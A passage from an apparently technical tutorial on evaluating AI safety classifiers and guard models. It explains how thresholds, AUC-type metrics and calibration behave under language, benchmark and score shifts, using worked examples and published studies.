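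Pooled AUC is 0.75 because a quarter of all comparisons pair an unsafe prompt in X with a higher-scoring safe prompt in Y. OVL and the JS divergence still indicate perfect separation, since no safe prompt shares a score with an unsafe one.

The mix of languages in the test set affects how visible the problem is in pooled AUC. If Y accounts for a share a of the safe prompts and a share b of the unsafe ones, pooled AUC is 1 − a(1 − b). With 10% of the safe prompts and 90% of the unsafe ones in Y, pooled AUC is 0.99. A classifier that scored every prompt in X 0.1 and every prompt in Y 0.5 would have an AUC of 0.90 on that test set, even though it only recognised the language.

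Separate thresholds of 0.3 for X and 0.7 for Y would remove all the errors. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) uses both per-language and global thresholds for a related task, detecting the hidden statistical patterns that some developers add to AI-generated text. It sets each language's threshold to keep FPR on unmarked text within a limit, and sets the global threshold the same way on the pooled text of all languages. The global threshold is the main setting because a deployment would use a single shared detector. With a limit of 5% in the example above, the global threshold would have to be above 0.5. It could then catch every unsafe prompt in Y, but none in X.

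A real classifier's score levels can differ between languages, and it can also rank examples worse in some of them. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. They looked for a pattern they call coupling, in which the languages with the most false alarms have the fewest misses. Coupling would be expected if a language's score level relative to a fixed threshold determined its errors. Languages X and Y are an extreme case because X has no false alarms and misses everything, while Y is the reverse.

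Coupling doesn't measure how well a system ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured AUC. Their test cases included pairs with similar wording but different meanings, such as a slur used as an attack and the same word used in solidarity. They compared each AUC with the balanced accuracy of an individual native-speaking annotator, and the AUC was lower in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems had higher AUCs in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, which separate thresholds can't fix. One system also had its worst false alarms and misses in the same language, which a difference in score level alone would not produce.

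FPR alone can therefore be misleading. A system that hardly ever flags anything in a language has a low FPR for that language but leaves its speakers unprotected. Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the language, which is difficult when people mix two languages in one message.

### Subgroup AUCs

Researchers detecting toxic comments faced a similar problem in the late 2010s. Their classifiers often gave harmless comments high scores for mentioning an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) explains that a low AUC on the whole test set does not show which terms cause the problem.

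Dixon and colleagues proposed an early remedy, pinned AUC, in 2018. It combines all the examples from one group with an equally large random sample of the full test set. If language Y makes up only 5% of each class in the example above, pooled AUC is 0.95 but pinned AUC for Y is about 0.75, which makes the problem much easier to notice. However, pinned AUC does not show whether the group's scores are too high or too low.

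*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) replaced it with three AUCs. Borkan and colleagues call the examples outside the group the background.

- Subgroup AUC compares the group's unsafe examples with its own safe examples.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares unsafe background examples with the group's safe examples. A low value means that the group's safe examples score too high, which leads to false alarms.
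- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares safe background examples with the group's unsafe examples. A low value means that the group's unsafe examples score too low, which leads to misses.

These AUCs are 1, 0 and 1 for language Y, and 1, 1 and 0 for language X. Pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs from the four comparisons between the groups' safe and unsafe examples, weighted by the number of pairs. If Y makes up 5% of each class, its BPSN comparison covers only 4.75% of the pairs, so even an AUC of 0 there lowers pooled AUC by less than 0.05. Reporting each comparison separately reveals errors on the small group that barely change pooled AUC.

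A group's scores can also shift upward without changing any of the three AUCs. For example, safe and unsafe prompts might score 0.1 and 0.8 in one language, and 0.3 and 0.9 in another. Every unsafe prompt still outscores every safe one, but a threshold of 0.3 would flag all the safe prompts in the second language. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) describes another metric from Borkan and colleagues, the Average Equality Gap, which detects such shifts. It computes an AUC between the group's scores and the background's within one class, and the size of the gap is that AUC's distance from ½. In this example, the gap for the safe class is 0.5, the maximum.

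The three AUCs became widely known through a 2019 Kaggle competition. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes how the organisers used a power mean to combine the values for nine identity groups into one number. The competition used a power of −5, which gives the lowest values the most weight. If eight groups had an AUC of 0.95 and one had 0.60, the power mean would be 0.83, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.91.

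These metrics require testers to know which group each example belongs to. They also can't detect a shift that affects all groups equally, because they use only the order of the scores.

### Thresholds transferred to a new benchmark

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested whether a threshold chosen on one benchmark keeps its false positive rate on another. They prompted seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to answer U for unsafe or S for safe. The score is the probability that the first token is U, counting only U and S as possible answers.

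Each model received 15 wordings of the prompt, all with the same task and labels. Some allowed only the label and others allowed a short explanation after it. The score of a single input varied considerably between wordings, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and benchmark. Most of this variation came from paraphrasing, since 87% of the variance was between prompts with the same output format. Models also made more errors on inputs whose scores varied more. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, the error rate was 15% for the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least and 53% for the tenth whose scores varied most.

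Weng and colleagues then chose thresholds on the 8,109 training images of UnsafeBench. Each threshold had the highest TPR possible with an FPR of at most 5%. They applied these thresholds unchanged to 2,037 UnsafeBench test images and to the 4,031 examples in HoliSafe-Bench, and averaged the results over the seven models:

| Score | FPR, UnsafeBench | TPR, UnsafeBench | FPR, HoliSafe-Bench | TPR, HoliSafe-Bench |
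|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 wordings | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Wording with the lowest log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Wording with the highest TPR within the FPR limit | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| One wording, calibrated | 5.1% | 28.3% | 19.5% | 44.8% |
| Mean of all 15 wordings, calibrated | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |

FPR stayed close to 5% on new images from the same benchmark but more than tripled on HoliSafe-Bench. TPR also rose, which might look like an improvement in a report that omitted FPR.

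Calibrating the mean scores improved them as probabilities, with log loss on HoliSafe-Bench falling from 0.743 to 0.651 nats. But calibration preserved the order of the scores, and the threshold moved with them, so every prompt stayed on the same side of the threshold. Weng and colleagues checked 127,428 decisions at corresponding thresholds, and calibration had changed none of them. The calibrated single wording has a different FPR from the other single wordings because its selection procedure often chose a different wording.

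The averages combine several kinds of failure. The next table shows each model's mean over the 15 wordings. "Old threshold" is the threshold from UnsafeBench. The last two columns give TPR after refitting the threshold on each benchmark to an FPR of exactly 5%.

| Model | AUC, UnsafeBench | AUC, HoliSafe-Bench | FPR and TPR at old threshold, HoliSafe-Bench | TPR at 5% FPR, UnsafeBench | TPR at 5% FPR, HoliSafe-Bench |
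|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.762 | 0.750 | 2.6%, 26.3% | 22.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.766 | 0.739 | 10.0%, 42.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.790 | 0.731 | 19.8%, 49.7% | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.763 | 0.668 | 27.0%, 44.8% | 26.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.780 | 0.688 | 21.0%, 41.5% | 33.6% | 12.2% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.761 | 0.718 | 25.0%, 54.4% | 26.6% | 19.8% |
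| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.708 | 0.603 | 16.4%, 26.1% | 22.0% | 11.3% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the problem is mainly the threshold. With the old threshold, its FPR on HoliSafe-Bench was twice the limit, but after refitting, it caught a larger share of unsafe examples there than on UnsafeBench. Qwen3-VL-4B's old threshold was too strict for HoliSafe-Bench, so the model caught fewer unsafe examples than it could have within the FPR limit. TPR at 5% FPR was about half as high on HoliSafe-Bench as on UnsafeBench for Qwen3-VL-30B, and just over a third as high for Gemma 3, so these two models' scores separated the classes less well on HoliSafe-Bench.

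The refitted thresholds use labels from the same examples on which Weng and colleagues measured TPR, so they show what the scores allow rather than what an operator would have achieved. Some of the shift may also come from a change in task. In UnsafeBench the classifier judges whether an image is unsafe, while in HoliSafe-Bench it judges an image combined with a request, and the prompts differ accordingly.

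### When the ranking is lost

Changing only the prompt's wording can reverse a model's ranking of safe and unsafe content. With one of the 15 prompts, the model is asked to answer U or S and may add an explanation in parentheses. On the UnsafeBench training data, this prompt gave an AUC of 0.43 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.37 for Gemma 3, while the other 14 gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.79 for both models. Weng and colleagues found that selecting the prompt with the lowest log loss still led to this one for both models, because they made many errors with it but were less confident in those errors than in the ones they made with the other prompts.

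*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a classifier can fail on a new benchmark. Under threshold shift, the scores of safe examples move relative to the threshold. Under ranking collapse, the scores no longer rank unsafe examples above safe ones. Moving the threshold can fix only threshold shift.

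They trained linear probes on the internal states of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. The training data came from VSCBench or MSSBench, two benchmarks that pair images with requests, and the test data came from the other benchmark. With four layers per model and two directions of transfer, this gave 16 tests. In each test, the initial threshold gave an FPR of 5% on held-out safe examples from the original benchmark. These are the results of four tests:

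| Model and transfer | AUC on new benchmark | FPR and TPR at old threshold | FPR and TPR at refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench to VSCBench, layer 11 | 0.630 | 79.5%, 91.1% | 5.1%, 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench to MSSBench, layer 11 | 0.580 | 2.3%, 9.9% | 5.0%, 16.6% |
| SmolVLM2, MSSBench to VSCBench, layer 23 | 0.486 | 67.2%, 62.5% | 4.2%, 2.8% |
| SmolVLM2, VSCBench to MSSBench, layer 23 | 0.478 | 3.6%, 5.3% | 5.0%, 8.6% |

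AUC on the new benchmark was between 0.48 and 0.67 in all 16 tests. At the old threshold, probes trained on MSSBench flagged 55% to 80% of the safe examples in VSCBench. Probes trained on VSCBench and tested on MSSBench had an FPR of at most 13.6%, sometimes below the 5% target, although they ranked examples just as poorly. An acceptable FPR at the old threshold is therefore no evidence that the classifier still works.

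To repair the thresholds, Zhang and colleagues converted each score to its position among the safe scores of its own benchmark. They tried this with means and standard deviations, with medians and interquartile ranges, and with ranks. An early version of their code standardised both the scores and the threshold with values from the same benchmark, which changed no decisions because every score stayed on the same side of the threshold.

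The corrected rank method brought FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 tests. But average TPR over the four layers was only 6% to 14%, depending on the model and direction, compared with 5% for random guessing. Even choosing the threshold with the new test examples' labels raised the upper end of the TPR range only to 15%.

Zhang and colleagues compare these values with TPRs of 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark itself. The highest values come from tests in which the same photographs appeared in the training and test data. When the researchers kept the photographs separate, the probes had TPRs of 30% to 41% and AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90. This fairer comparison still shows a large loss from transfer.

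The FPR of about 5% was measured on the same safe examples from the new benchmark that were used to refit the thresholds, so it does not predict FPR on other data. Zhang and colleagues withdrew an earlier estimate that transfer had reduced AUC by 0.23 to 0.49, because they had compared AUC over all pairs with a different quantity, the share of correctly ranked pairs within the same request. They do not identify the cause of the poor transfer.

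### Noise in the embeddings

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* studies a classifier that stays fixed while the model supplying its inputs changes. The classifier is a logistic regression trained on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. To simulate model updates, the study added disturbances to the test embeddings and rescaled each embedding to a length of 1. AUC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but the classifier's mean confidence, the probability it gives to its own verdict, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

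Random noise can make a score more extreme in either direction, so the classifier's confidence may stay high while its verdicts become random. In the paper, 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who tracked mean confidence might notice the drop to 0.73, but could not tell from it that the scores no longer ranked unsafe content above safe content.

The abstract describes the disturbance as small, with a magnitude of 0.02 that corresponds to a rotation of about 1°. We can check this with the paper's formula for random noise, which adds a normal variable with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates:

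1. The typical length of the noise is 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.
2. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has a length of 1.
3. The angle between the original and the disturbed embedding is therefore about arctan(0.60) ≈ 31°.

The paper reports an AUC of 0.4975 at a noise magnitude of 0.028, which rotates the embedding by about 40°. A 1° rotation would need noise of only about 0.0006 per coordinate. Even a change of 0.02 per coordinate is a large disturbance, because the typical coordinate of such an embedding is only 0.033.

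The figure of 1° does fit another disturbance in the study, directional drift, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. But this should hardly affect AUC. A linear classifier adds up weighted coordinates, so adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same constant to every score, as in the first shift of the worked example. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards changes this only slightly. Yet the paper reports AUCs between about 0.46 and 0.52 for all types of disturbance at their maximum size. This is hard to reconcile with its formula for directional drift, so the code may not match the formula.

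The study's theoretical explanation has a similar problem. It estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 and describes this as close to the point where classification fails. Under the same assumptions, though, the score is about 1 from the decision boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.60, which would reverse only about 5% of verdicts. The actual classifier standardises each coordinate first, which could amplify the noise, but the estimate omits this step.

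The paper also concludes that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify. The Fisher discriminant ratio, a measure of class separation, was 4.23 for the base model and 3.12 for the instruction-tuned one. But the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the other has 4 billion, so instruction tuning may not explain the difference. The paper acknowledges that real updates may affect embeddings differently from its simulations. The results show that a classifier can stay confident after it loses the ability to rank unsafe content above safe content, but they are weak evidence about how small an update can cause this.

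### Checking a classifier after a shift

To find out whether a classifier needs a new threshold or new training, testers can label a sample of the new data and take three steps:

1. Compute AUC, both for the whole sample and within each language or other group, and compare it with the value from the original test.
2. Compute TPR and FPR at the old threshold.
3. Refit the threshold on one part of the sample, for example to keep FPR within its original value, and compute TPR and FPR on the rest.

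With a maximum FPR of 0.25, the examples from the start of the section give these results:

| Case | AUC | TPR and FPR at old threshold | TPR and FPR at refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 0.1 | 0.869 | 0.65, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.25 |
| Only safe scores rise | 0.730 | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.25 |
| Two languages, one threshold | 0.750 pooled | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0 |
| Two languages, separate thresholds | 1 in each | – | 1, 0 |

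If AUC is unchanged and refitting the threshold restores the original rates, a new threshold is enough. If AUC has fallen within the groups too and refitting leaves TPR well below its original value, the classifier needs retraining or different inputs. A low pooled AUC with a high AUC within each group suggests that score levels differ between groups, which separate thresholds can correct.

The third step is necessary even when AUC has barely changed. For Qwen3-VL-4B, AUC fell slightly between the two benchmarks, while TPR at 5% FPR rose from 22% to 32%. Keeping some labelled examples out of the refitting also gives the operator an independent estimate of FPR. Zhang and colleagues have no such estimate for their repaired thresholds.

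## Compressed, saturated and rounded scores

Some classifiers squeeze their scores into a narrow range, and others push nearly all of them to 0 or 1. Compression that keeps the scores distinct and in order changes only the Wasserstein distance, but rounding and binning turn different scores into ties, which can make the other four metrics worse too.

### Compressing the worked example

The table shows the five-level classifier before and after several kinds of compression.

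| Case | AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.869 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.386 |
| Every score s becomes 0.05 + 0.2s | 0.869 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Compressed scores in bins 0.2 wide | 0.665 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.153 | 0.066 |
| Only unsafe scores of 0.7 and 0.9 fall to 0.5 | 0.776 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.423 | 0.234 |

When every score s becomes 0.05 + 0.2s, the five levels move to 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.23. W1 shrinks to a fifth of its value, and the other four measures stay the same. A threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing. Lowering it to 0.15 restores the original TPR of 0.85 and FPR of 0.25.

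Fixed bins reduce the measured separation more. Suppose a tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into five bins, each 0.2 wide. The lowest bin contains four of the five levels, with 98 safe and 65 unsafe prompts, and the next bin contains the other 2 safe and 35 unsafe prompts. The classifier now appears to give only two scores, so AUC is ½(1 + 0.35 − 0.02) = 0.665. The classifier still ranks every prompt as before, so the bins cause the entire loss. This problem mostly affects OVL and the JS divergence, because binning changes AUC and KS only if a monitoring system stores histograms instead of scores.

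Quantile bins avoid most of this loss. The tester pools the scores of both classes and sets the boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of prompts. An order-preserving change moves the boundaries along with the scores, so every prompt stays in its bin. With five quantile bins, the compressed scores reproduce the original values. With four, the levels 0.11 and 0.15 share a bin, but the results are still close to the original, with an AUC of 0.851, a KS of 0.55, an OVL of 0.45 and a JS divergence of 0.337 bits.

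Bins of equal width between the lowest and highest score would also work here, but they are sensitive to outliers. A single prompt that scored 0.95 would widen each of the five bins to 0.176, and all the other prompts would fall in the lowest bin.

### When only the unsafe scores move

Compression can also affect only one class. Suppose attackers learn to add wording that makes openly harmful prompts look borderline, so unsafe prompts that used to score 0.7 or 0.9 now score 0.5. Now 85 unsafe prompts score 0.5 and none score higher, while ten safe prompts still score 0.7 or 0.9.

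AUC drops to 0.776, mainly because those ten safe prompts now outscore every unsafe one. W1 drops to 0.234, and the difference between the class means drops further, to 0.186, because matching the safe scores to the unsafe ones now involves moving some of them down. KS stays at 0.60 because the best threshold is still 0.5 and the same 85 unsafe and 25 safe prompts score at or above it.

However, OVL and the JS divergence improve. Most unsafe prompts now score 0.5, along with only 15 safe prompts, and every prompt with a higher score is safe. OVL, the sum of the smaller share at each level, is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30. A rule that flagged only prompts scoring exactly 0.5 would have a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.15, better than any single threshold.

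An operator who uses a single threshold gains nothing from this improvement and may catch far fewer unsafe prompts. If the operator can accept an FPR of at most 10%, the threshold has to be 0.7, which used to catch 65 of the 100 unsafe prompts and now catches none.

### Saturation and rounding

Scores are saturated when nearly all of them are very close to 0 or 1. This often happens when a guard model is overconfident. We can imitate saturation in the worked example by multiplying the log-odds of every score by 10 and then rounding the resulting probabilities to three decimal places.

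| Original score | After multiplying the log-odds | Rounded | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000000003 | 0.000 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.000 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.9998 | 1.000 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999999997 | 1.000 | 2 | 35 |

Before rounding, AUC is still 0.869. Rounding merges the two lowest levels and the two highest, so AUC drops to 0.839 and JS divergence falls from 0.358 to 0.323 bits. KS and OVL don't change because the best threshold doesn't fall between levels that merged. W1 rises from 0.386 to 0.575, so the saturated classifier looks much better by that metric.

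The loss is largest at low false positive rates (FPRs). Before rounding, the classifier caught 35% of unsafe prompts at an FPR of 2%. After rounding, the strictest threshold that flags anything has an FPR of 10%, so an operator with a limit of 2% can't use the classifier.

Saturated scores can also tie without deliberate rounding. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. The format has much finer steps near 0, so most of the ties form among the highest scores, where an operator with a strict FPR limit has to place the threshold. Testers can reduce the problem by subtracting the model's raw output for "safe" from its raw output for "unsafe" in a more precise format, and storing the result, which is the log-odds, instead of the probability.

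*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of scores were saturated at 0 or 1 in a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. At an FPR of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its TPR. A likely reason is that the reasoning settles the verdict before the model produces it, so the probability of the verdict token no longer reflects doubts about the text. A guard that gave only a label had smoother scores, which left room to adjust the threshold.

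### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A verdict's confidence is the score if the classifier flags the text and 1 minus the score if it doesn't. The tester groups the verdicts into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

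| Confidence | Prompts | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92 | 85 | 0.924 |
| 0.7 | 73 | 55 | 0.753 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 0.571 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 4.3%. After saturation and rounding, 165 verdicts have a confidence of 1, but only 140 of them are correct, and ECE rises to 13.8% although no verdict has changed. A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier separates the classes. A classifier that scored every prompt 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 on this test set and an AUC of 0.5.

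Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. Two Aegis guards and MD-Judge gave less extreme confidence scores. Average ECE ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the original Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% on responses.

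These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench. All 239 of those prompts are unsafe, so the high ECE mostly reflects prompts that Llama Guard confidently classified as safe. AUC is undefined on this set because it contains no safe prompts.

One of the paper's main examples is hard to explain by overconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 score means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. If both figures come from the same prompts, most of the ECE must come from correct verdicts with low confidence.

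*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models with four guard models on the same items. The items came from seven safety benchmarks, with 198 to 200 from each, and about half were harmful. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The last column gives the error rate averaged over all shares of items handled automatically, with the most confident items handled first.

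| Model | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5% | 5.9 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5% | 2.7 | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9% | 6.2 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 8.1 | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8% | 5.7 | 3.5% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 9.0 | 11.8% | 30.0% |

OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had the same ECE before the repair, but OLMo's average error rate was five times as high. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, which its ECE does not reflect. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on harmless ones.

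The guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models. Their ECEs ranged from 7.6% (Aegis) to 17.8% (ShieldGemma) on six of the benchmarks, against a mean of 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage on the benchmarks that share their names because their training data overlapped with those benchmarks. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 13%.

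*Safety Reconstructed* also found that a guard with good separation isn't always well calibrated. Qwen3Guard had a high area under the precision-recall curve, but it had a higher ECE than LLaDA-Guard and made more errors with confidence above 90%. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the guards compared, 8.75%.

### Which repairs change which metrics

Developers can recalibrate scores without retraining the classifier. Most of these repairs preserve the ranking, so they can't improve separation as AUC measures it.

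| Repair | Effect on the log-odds | AUC, KS, OVL and JS | W1 | Verdicts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Divides them by a constant | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Platt scaling | Multiplies them by one constant and adds another | Unchanged | Changes | Can change |
| Contextual or batch calibration | Adds a constant | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Isotonic regression | Replaces them with a step function | Can change | Can change | Can change |

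*Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that temperature scaling keeps binary scores in the same order. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so no score crosses 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B therefore still flags 85% of the harmless items after scaling, but with scores closer to 0.5.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the score, as *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) explains. The table applies when the regression uses the log-odds and higher scores go with unsafe labels. The regression adds a constant that can move scores across 0.5, which can correct a tendency to flag too much or too little. The constant can also change which verdicts have the lowest confidence, and therefore which ones an operator sends to human reviewers.

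*Beyond ECE* (2026) adds a condition for classifiers with more than two classes. Platt scaling preserves the AUC of each class exactly if the developer applies it to each class separately. If software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, each probability also depends on the other classes' scores, so the ranking of examples within a class's scores can change. This could affect a guard that outputs a separate probability for each category of harm.

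### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of an unsafe label never falls as the score rises. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes how the pair-adjacent violators algorithm finds the best-fitting function of this kind. For scores with separate levels, it works as follows:

1. Compute the share of unsafe examples at each level.
2. If a level has a higher share than the next level up, merge the two and give both their joint share.
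3. Repeat until the shares no longer fall anywhere.

In the original worked example, the share of unsafe prompts rises with each score level, from 9% to 95%, so the algorithm merges no levels and all the metrics except W1 stay the same. When the highest unsafe scores fall to 0.5, the shares are 9%, 29%, 85%, 0% and 0%. The algorithm merges the top three levels, where 85 of 110 prompts are unsafe, and gives them all a score of 0.77.

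These ties raise AUC from 0.776 to 0.819 because the ten safe prompts that used to outscore all the unsafe ones now tie with most of them. But OVL rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and the JS divergence falls from 0.423 to 0.303 bits, because the merged level no longer shows that the prompts at 0.7 and 0.9 were all safe. KS stays at 0.60, which now equals 1 − OVL.

*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. AUC therefore can't fall on the examples used for the fit, but it can fall on new examples, since a flat step may cover scores whose order was informative. The risk is greatest if developers fit the regression on the classifier's own training data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* points out that a classifier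 that separates its training examples perfectly would then get only scores of 0 and 1.

### Calibration on new data

Hu fitted each temperature on items from the same benchmarks as the test items, which is a favourable case. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on a single benchmark, XSTest, and applied them to the others. Their gains were much smaller. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's average on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

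They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. It measures the model's bias by taking the probabilities it gives an input without content, such as a single space, and divides the probabilities for each prompt by these. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005 = 199. This raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench prompts fell from 6.3% to 0.1%, but only because they are all unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for most of the other guards.

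Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the model's average prediction on a batch of unlabelled examples. If most of the batch really is unsafe, the method wrongly corrects for this as if it were bias. On the HarmBench prompts, for example, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.8% to 23.3%.

Even perfect recalibration is correct for only one share of unsafe examples. If half of the test examples are unsafe, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one prompt in a hundred is unsafe, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. Adding a constant to the log-odds makes this correction and keeps the ranking. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* studies the related case of models trained after many examples of the common class were removed. It proves that standard Platt scaling, with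 probabilities as the input to its logistic regression, can't properly calibrate even a perfect model of this kind. The regression can make the correction if it uses log-odds as its input instead.

Scores can rank examples usefully on new data even when they are poorly calibrated. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, then tested them on datasets left out of training. Across 15 combinations of guard and predictor, average AUC ranged from 0.554 to 0.781, so some predictors ranked errors usefully, but ECE was at least 20.6% in every case. These results are for raw probabilities, so they don't show how much temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression would have helped.

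Better calibration can still make a confidence threshold easier to transfer to new data. *UniGuard* (2026) used development data to set a threshold that would accept at least 80% of its model's verdicts. On three new benchmarks, the share accepted was 73% to 78% with a method called asymmetric calibration and 34% to 42% without it.

### Judges with five-point scales

A judge that rates texts from 1 to 5 produces the same kind of data as the worked example. If the ratings 1 to 5 replaced the scores 0.1 to 0.9, only W1 would change, to 1.93 rating points.

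Such scales limit the choice of thresholds. An operator with an FPR limit of 5% can flag only texts rated 5, for a TPR of 35%, because also flagging those rated 4 gives an FPR of 10%. If the judge used only three labels, merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, AUC would drop to 0.839, as it did for the saturated scores.

If the judge's token probabilities are available, testers can break many of the ties by using the expected rating, which is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.6.

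Hu's results suggest that the finer score is often worth having. The six general-purpose models also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for every model, but were worse at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. For OLMo, the ratings had an ECE of 4.0% and an average error rate of 30.5%, compared with 12.7% and 24.6% for the token probabilities.

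The wording and number of rating levels also affect the scores. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, had three automated judges rate the same texts on their usual four- or five-level scales and on scales with three and seven levels. The texts were about humour, helpfulness and summaries rather than safety. Changing the format shifted the ratings, even after conversion to a common range, but often preserved the ranking. If a safety judge behaved the same way, changing its scale would not change its AUC, but its operator would need to reset the threshold.

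## How the choice and number of test examples change the values

All five metrics describe a classifier on one particular test set. Adding easy examples increases the measured separation without any change to the classifier. With few examples, every metric except AUC shows some separation on average even if the scores are pure noise.

### Easy and hard examples

Suppose we make the test in the worked example easier by replacing half of the safe prompts with trivial ones, such as greetings, that score 0, while the other half keep their original mix of scores. We could instead make the test harder by leaving out the 50 safe prompts that score 0.1. The unsafe prompts don't change in either case, so TPR at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.85.

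| Safe prompts in the test set | AUC | KS | OVL | JS (bits) | W1 | FPR at 0.5 |
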